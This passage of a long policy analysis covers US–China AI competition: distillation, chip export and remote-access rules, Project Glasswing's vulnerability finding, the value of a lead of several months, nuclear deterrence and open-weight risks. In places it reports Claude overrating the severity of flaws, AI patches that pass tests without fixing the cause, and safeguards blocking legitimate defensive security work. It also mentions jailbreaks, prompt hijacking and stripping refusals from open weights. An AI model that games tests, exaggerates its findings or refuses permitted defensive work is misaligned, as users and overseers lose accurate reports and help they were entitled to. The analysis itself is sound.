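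Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of K3's ability, because the main stage of training such a large model takes much longer than two weeks. They don't rule out a short final round of training on Fable 5's answers, and they have no bearing on Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had distilled older Claude models. The general accusation against Moonshot therefore has some support, though it comes from a competitor, while the White House has offered very little evidence for the specific claim about Fable 5.

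Later reporting strengthens the general accusation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report from November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A company that had not relied on American models would have little reason to look for replacements.

People also disagree about whether this amounts to theft. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones. Creating fraudulent accounts to get around those restrictions is easier to condemn than distillation itself. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard method and said it was open to acting against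 intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The same official said Washington believed that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, telling Reuters that better engineering, algorithms, training data and model design had also helped. Chinese companies have clearly distilled American models on a large scale, but nobody outside those companies can say how many months it saved them.

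### What the chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

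The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 for AI training but had slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for connection speed and added one for processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed just below the new limits but had fast memory, making it well suited to running finished models.

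| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Nvidia's answer to the 2022 rule; licence needed since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Nvidia's answer to the 2023 rule; stopped in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Barred |

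The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 because it considered the chip too dangerous to sell, then reversed the decision three months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further in January 2026. It allowed the bureau to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The bureau justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

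### Smuggled and rented chips

A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips gets the same hardware its American competitors use. But it is hard to assemble tens of thousands of matching chips in secret, and the company cannot easily ask the manufacturer for repairs.

The largest public case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A former head of Megaspeed reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to the former Megaspeed head. The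 investigation has not established how many chips reached China, so the value of the deals is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling.

Renting chips abroad is simpler. A Chinese developer sends its data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, trains a model on Nvidia chips there, and brings the weights back to China, which the chips themselves never enter. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that the controls on physical exports did not cover such remote access, and the House has passed his bill to include it. The developer gets to use modern chips without smuggling them, but it has to trust the data centre's owner with its data and can lose access whenever the owner or a government decides to cut it off.

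The American allegation about K3's chips involves both buying and renting. According to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, Kratsios said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which Chinese companies may not buy. If Moonshot acquired the servers without a licence, it broke the rules wherever it put them. If it only rented time on another company's servers in Thailand, whether it broke the rules was much less clear in July 2026. Kratsios's word "likely" also leaves open whether the machines trained K3.

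The Information later reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). This makes it more plausible that Moonshot depended on foreign chips, but doesn't show whether Moonshot got them illegally.

### The rule of November 2026

The bureau filed a rule on remote access for public inspection on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the bureau published it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. ABC News had reported on 16 November that the rule was already in effect.

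An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, and chips whose owner decides only later to rent them to Chinese customers.

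"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 hours, which would take 750 chips about five months. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough foreign compute for experiments and small models without triggering the rule, but training a model as large as K3 this way would be very slow.

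The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share their work. A customer could get round it by renting just under the limit from several unconnected owners. Training one model across such sites is difficult, though developers are getting better at it. The exporter must also know who the real customer is, but intermediaries like the ones that hide users of Claude could also hide tenants of data centres.

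Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence even if the buyer has no link to China. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

Accounts differ on what a 90-day period in the rule covers. Johnson says it gives companies with pending or ongoing chip sales time to get their licences. Morrison Foerster, citing the relevant paragraph, says it applies to data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese firms. Those data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day exemption covers some shipments already in transit. The law firm's account is more specific and probably right. If so,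 new shipments needed licences immediately, but many existing rentals could continue through the winter.

The rule also repeals most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Biden administration issued that framework in its last week to create a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The new rule revives part of the idea by requiring licences for chips going to countries that are not adversaries.

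Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule that Commerce issued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. American chip policy thus depends partly on how Trump's talks with Xi are going, which makes it hard for companies in either country to plan.

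### Chinese chips and the case against controls

Chips made in China would free Chinese developers from all these rules. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the AI chips Huawei made that year would have about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and increasing its output faster. McGuire favours export controls, and these are forecasts, but Huawei would still be far behind even if it did several times better than he expected.

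Estimates of total compute also show a large American advantage. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Epoch's data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. It also assigned clusters to countries by location, so a cluster in Malaysia used entirely by Alibaba would have counted as Malaysian.

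Huang argued for years that the controls would backfire. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Chinese developers that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei can use the money to develop better chips. Engineers also write software for the chips they have, so each year without Nvidia makes it easier for China to continue without it. Huang wanted Washington to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it.

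Supporters of controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have paid for one anyway. Events since 2025 mostly support this view. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and China now favours domestic chips in public contracts. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, so Huawei cannot raise output to meet extra demand as easily as an ordinary manufacturer could.

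Both sides can be right over different periods. Controls probably give China a stronger chip industry in ten or fifteen years than it would otherwise have, but leave it with fewer good chips until then. That trade-off makes more sense for someone who expects AI to become decisive by 2030 than for someone who agrees with Jeffrey Ding that its effects will take decades. Selling chips while restricting the machines that make them would avoid part of the problem, but it would give Chinese developers the compute that the controls are meant to deny them.

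### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, even though US export controls became much stricter that year. This could mean that the controls don't work, that China would have caught up without them, or that smuggling, renting computing power and distillation cancelled their effect.

A rough calculation shows how far a shortage of compute should set a follower back. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, and the follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute. If both have the same methods and use their compute in the same way, the follower reaches the leader's present ability after log *k* / log *r* years. An older estimate by Epoch AI puts *r* at about 3 for language models, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about two years. Even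 if *r* were 10, the lag would be one year.

The real lag is shorter than either. American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and competing with each other, so the leading developer's advantage over a company like Moonshot may be smaller than the national figures suggest. Rented chips and distillation probably also shorten the lag. If the new rule halved a company's compute, the same formula implies a delay of nearly eight months if *r* is 3, and less than four if *r* is 10.

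The clearest sign of a shortage so far has been in serving customers. Liu and Zhang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* that Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July, days after releasing K3, because demand was approaching the limit of its computers. A company needs a large cluster for some months to train a model, but it needs chips to run the model for as long as people use it. Controls may therefore restrict how widely China can use its best models more than they delay their development. That would matter for large-scale military or economic use, but it would offer little protection against a small team of hackers.

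By late November, training was showing signs of delay too. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign compute, in which case Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027.

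Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag, even if each new model is no further behind at release than the last. If a model is *L* months behind at release and the next one comes *T* months later, the average lag over that time is *L* + *T*/2. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve therefore adds three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before the next release.

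These reports are limited evidence because they rely on unnamed insiders, and a company that is late with a model has reason to blame Washington. The rule was only a week old, so it had so far caused only fear of delays. Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times as large. If that is right, Chinese developers are still finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models.

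The rental market offers some independent support. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. Prices can fall for other reasons, but the search for new customers indicates that the data centres expected to lose Chinese ones.

Ahmed's forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind appeared on 27 November, two days after The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* and a day after the Reuters story. It probably draws on the same reporting, and it is much weaker evidence than a measured gap. Even a nine-month lag would be only a month longer than the one CAISI measured in April, before any of the new restrictions.

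Kimi K4 will be a better test of the restrictions. If Moonshot releases it in January 2027, six months after K3, and it is about as close to the best American models as K3 was, the restrictions will have achieved little so far. If it comes in the summer and is further behind, supporters of chip controls and of action against distillation will both claim credit. American companies and officials tightened both at about the same time, so a single late model will not show which mattered more.

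## What a lead of several months is worth

If tighter restrictions add a few months to China's lag, the value of those months depends on how the United States and its allies use them. The best-documented case of using such a lead is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and shared only with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Their head start would last until another developer released an equally capable model to everyone.

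### The reasoning behind Project Glasswing

Anthropic described three of the model's early finds. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw for 27 years that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. FFmpeg, a video program built into many other products, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

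Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Attackers have historically exploited just 5–6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and writing the code to exploit one takes experts a lot of time. A model that can write this code alone, within minutes or hours, removes much of the protection that this difficulty provides.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore only delay the danger. The delay protects software users if people can find, check and report a flaw, then write and install a patch, before attackers get a similar model.

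Anthropic began with about 50 organisations. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In October it moved all these organisations into a wider scheme with three levels of access, which any qualifying security team can apply to join.

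Many organisations that needed protection still had little or no access to Mythos. Just Security mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford modern defences, and European allies who had little access in the spring. At least one group had also got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, so even in the first weeks the defenders were not the only ones using the model.

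### How much the defenders repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depended on how quickly they could verify, report and patch them.

Outsiders can follow only part of this work. No public count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. But Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and publishes the results on a dashboard. The table compares Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November with those for May, which Openwall (2026) recorded at the time.

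| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these months maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported new flaws.

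VulnCheck, a security company, found that a much lower share of flaws had been fixed, about 4%. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers. Poireault (2026) covered the result in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

Maintainers have released patches for 629 of the reported flaws, not 217. The higher figure comes from the dashboard, which counts every reported flaw that has since been patched, whether or not the maintainers replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual finds.

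Even the 12% figure understates how quickly maintainers worked, because more than half of the reports had reached them since about the start of September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger then listed about 2,300 flaws that maintainers had received or fixed. The 629 patches equal roughly a quarter of that number. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, which often takes weeks or months more.

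The main shortage is of people to check candidate vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of the reviewed finds to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without this check, some at their request.

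Unchecked reports leave maintainers to do the checking, and many turn out to be of little value. The team behind curl, a widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones, according to VulnCheck. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but the severity ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

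AI could in principle write the patches too, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. These were hard cases, and both companies have since released better models, but the results explain why maintainers still want a person to check each patch.

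The value of each repair also depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. If software contains so many flaws that two searches seldom turn up the same ones, fixing a few hundred barely hinders an attacker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a flaw that matches another of the company's own finds. The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 between September and November is therefore weak evidence for Garrity's view that other people are finding Anthropic's flaws first. Better evidence is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, but 18 is too few to settle how much the searches overlap.

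VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. It concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number is just as consistent with the programme having worked, since Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them first. Attackers also had no freely available model of this class for most of the period.

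### When other developers caught up

Some experts doubt that Anthropic had much of a lead to use. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Later the same month, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. The lead in finding flaws may therefore have lasted about two months.

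The lead lasted longer for carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump that spring, so Anthropic was soon not the only American company with this capability. But in July, UK AISI and CAISI still found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models.

Moonshot then trained K3 further, using much more computing power for this stage than before, and released the result in October as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. These had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones, including antivirus software that reacts in real time. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1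 Pro complied with all the testers' requests, and they did not have to get around any safeguards.

Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, and AISI describes it as representing the closed-model frontier in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview in about six and a half months, and anyone could download an equivalent model after about seven. That gap is within AISI's usual estimate and shorter than the projections for general ability had suggested.

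The match is approximate. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one of the networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. A model that succeeds in two of ten tries could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so either model might be much better than the other.

On 2 November, two days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, 4,458 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still lacked a known patch. Anthropic keeps the details private, so attackers would have to find the flaws again, and defenders had newer models by then. But the lead had been too short for most open-source projects to patch their flaws, though large software companies and a minority of projects had enough time.

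### Tasks two to five times shorter

A lag in months can also be expressed as a difference in the work that two models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

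If a rival is *L* months behind and both countries progress at this rate, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/3.6)

If the rival lags by four months, the leader's model can manage tasks 2.2 times as long as the rival's can. If the lag is eight months, the ratio is 4.7. So when the leader's model can manage 27-hour tasks, the rival's can manage tasks of roughly 6 to 12.5 hours.

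The lead matters most for tasks of intermediate length. The leader's model can carry out a network attack that would take a human expert 20 hours, while the rival's usually cannot. Both models can do shorter tasks, and people can divide some longer ones into pieces that the weaker model can do. A country whose models handle tasks a fifth as long is therefore not five times weaker.

The formula also holds only if the pace is constant. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a rival six months behind would be limited to tasks a tenth as long as the leader's, instead of about a third.

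METR's estimate is most reliable for work whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lead of several months will therefore be worth more to a government that wants working code than to one that wants good strategic judgement.

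### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. He argued that whether anyone gets one depends on how long the jump to superintelligence takes compared with the gap between competitors. If the jump takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish it before the next project starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a jump lasting some months could lead to either outcome.

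Aschenbrenner expects that AI that does its own research will make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. If progress sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

METR looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic in October. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase, and it saw nothing that would prevent a further one. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead is worth a year of ordinary progress, far less than Aschenbrenner's five.

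Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up competitors.

A further speed-up would require the feedback loop to keep working. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure of the second, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and extra researchers, human or AI, may eventually fail to make up for a shortage of it. The doubling in speed rules out the most pessimistic views about such a shortage, but a shortage could still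 begin to matter later. Davidson therefore considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did, but "far from inevitable".

### Whether nuclear forces would survive

A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack is hard to dominate, however far behind it is in AI. For this reason, pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a decisive advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear forces at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

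James Fearon argues that nuclear forces would survive advances in AI because their owners would adopt countermeasures. A country that fears that a rival can track its mobile missiles could move them more often, surround them with decoys, jam the rival's sensors or build more missiles. The defender has the easier task because it has to save only a few weapons, while the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them.

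Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or 37%, so at least one launcher would probably survive. In practice the outcomes would be linked, because an attacker who learned how to track one submarine might be able to track all of the same type. That makes complete success more likely than 37%, but a leader who ordered the attack would still be risking whole cities on an untested system.

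*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case. Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and his co-author Lalwani think most leaders would not attempt a first strike without complete certainty of success, which AI cannot provide. Even if a strike destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's arsenal, they said, the remaining 5% could do vast damage to the United States. China had at least 600 warheads in 2025, so 5% would be about 30. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems might not prevent retaliation either, because some states have arranged to launch automatically if they lose contact.

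AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* presents the opposite view. It predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth. The leading country could then prepare for a first strike faster than a weaker one could build countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly concede this. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they accept that very fast progress in AI could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" before other states adapt.

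Fearon's argument is stronger against a lead of months than against one of several years. The leader would have to design, build and deploy a system able to find and destroy nearly all of the follower's weapons before the follower had similar AI to help hide them. The follower would need years to build new submarines, but it could move launchers or add decoys much sooner. But the quickest countermeasures include delegating launch decisions to machines, so a threatened state might keep its deterrent only by making accidental war more likely.

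### Factories, procurement and spies

Even without threatening its rivals' nuclear forces, the leading country might hope to overwhelm them with better conventional weapons, but it would first have to build those weapons. The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, 14 years after the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the fighter. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but engineers would still have to test prototypes and equip factories, crews would have to train, and Congress would have to approve the money.

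Simpler weapons can be produced much faster. Ukraine made relatively few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but more than a million in 2024. This is the best recent evidence that a country can transform its arsenal quickly, yet the change still took longer than the United States' lead, which is four to eight months by most estimates. Even the automated factories that Aschenbrenner expects would need robots, and today's factories would have to build the first ones.

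The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows how much production can limit a technological lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute American restraint in those years to ethical, political and normative constraints. A shortage of atomic bombs probably mattered too, since the United States had only about 50 in mid-1948.

Spies can also shorten a lead. The Soviet Union used designs stolen from the Manhattan Project to help build the atomic bomb it first tested in 1949. A thief could copy an AI model's weights in hours. Keeping a model unreleased can protect it from distillation, but to make any use of it, the developer still has to give many employees, contractors and partners access. The intrusion into Mythos came through a vendor while Anthropic was tightly restricting access.

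These limits mostly do not apply to cyber operations, because an attacker needs no new factory and can use a model within days. If a lead of several months gives a country a sudden advantage, it will probably be here. An intelligence service could use the time to enter many foreign networks and leave hidden ways back in, which might still work after the rival had caught up. That access would be valuable in a later war, but it would not be enough to dominate a nuclear power.

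### What evidence would favour each side

If METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up to five or ten times its old pace with little additional computing power, Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's argument would gain a lot of support. A sudden improvement on tasks that need judgement, such as designing evaluations, would also support it, because AI would then be doing work that currently depends on people. If research stays at about twice its old pace until companies install more chips, the shortage of computing power that Davidson describes is the more likely explanation.

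Another sign that an American company was pulling away through automated research would be Chinese models falling further behind on tests of ability, even if their lag in months stayed the same. K3.1 Pro is evidence that this gap in ability has not widened so far in cyber operations, but American companies may not be releasing their strongest models.

On the military side, the time from a new design to large-scale production matters more than any benchmark. The argument from factories and procurement would be weaker if an advanced missile or aircraft went from first design to thousands of copies within a year. Fearon's case would be weaker if navies that now rely on submarines began to act as though rivals could find those submarines, for example by moving warheads to other launchers. It would be stronger if cheap decoys kept defeating AI-assisted searches in exercises.

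The best evidence on Glasswing will come from attacks made after November 2026, when attackers could first download K3.1 Pro. If most of these attacks use flaws that Anthropic reported months earlier, defenders had enough warning and failed to act on it. If most use flaws that nobody had reported, faster patching would not have stopped them.

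## What happens if rivals deploy without coordination

No agreement required Moonshot to consult a foreign government before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, just as none requires American companies to consult Beijing. Such a release can cause trouble abroad in several ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others. A rival's spies may use a model against other countries. Criminals may use it because its developer did little to stop them, and states that could not have built it may download a copy. A model may also do something nobody intended, and a foreign government may mistake it for an attack.

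### Deliberate use and weak safeguards

A government can use its best model for espionage or sabotage without releasing it to anyone. Rules on safeguards would not prevent this, because a developer can switch the safeguards off for its own government's security services. Coordination can at most produce promises about targets, and these have a poor record. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relies on the American lead instead. In November 2026 he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

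Safeguards matter more against criminals and amateurs, who have to use whatever models they can get. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, run filters that check requests and answers, and close suspicious accounts. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Earlier that month CAISI (2026) had found that GLM-5.2 would also help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting both jailbreaks and hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page.

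The cyber results do not show that American models would have refused the same tasks, because the institutes tested those models with their system-level safeguards off. The biology finding is better evidence of a difference, since CAISI compared how often the models refused.

An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that American safeguards do block cyber work, including some that they should allow. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to use closed American models in its defence, but the safeguards blocked the requests. The team used a Chinese open model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A developer can reduce this problem by checking who its customers are and giving security teams wider access, as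 Anthropic now does, but this takes time that a company under attack may not have.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply to people who run their own copies. The model's trained refusals remain, but users can remove them with a modest amount of further training. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust those are. Better refusals would therefore hinder beginners but not a competent intelligence service or criminal group.

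Government tests also come too late to affect such a release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Zhipu published the weights. The K3 results appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing that model. Neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot, even if the results had been alarming.

States that cannot build a frontier model can still run one if they can download its weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so three could hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights. The three servers might cost around a million dollars, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions on AI in 2026. North Korea, which has skilled hackers but no frontier developer, would need only to download the weights and smuggle in a few servers.

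If Chinese developers keep publishing their best weights, any government with a small data centre will be only as far behind the United States as China is. So if China soon matches American models, these governments will too. They could not serve a model to millions of people or train the next one, but they could run many attempts to break into a network.

This gives Beijing reason to worry too, because others can use a Chinese model against China. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Its paper argues that neither China nor the United States would benefit from this.

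An agreement on safeguards would achieve little unless it also covered the decision to publish model weights. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open models among the issues the two governments need to discuss. China would find it hard to accept limits on open weights, because open models win it customers and support in developing countries. Many American companies also oppose them.

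### Accidents that look like attacks

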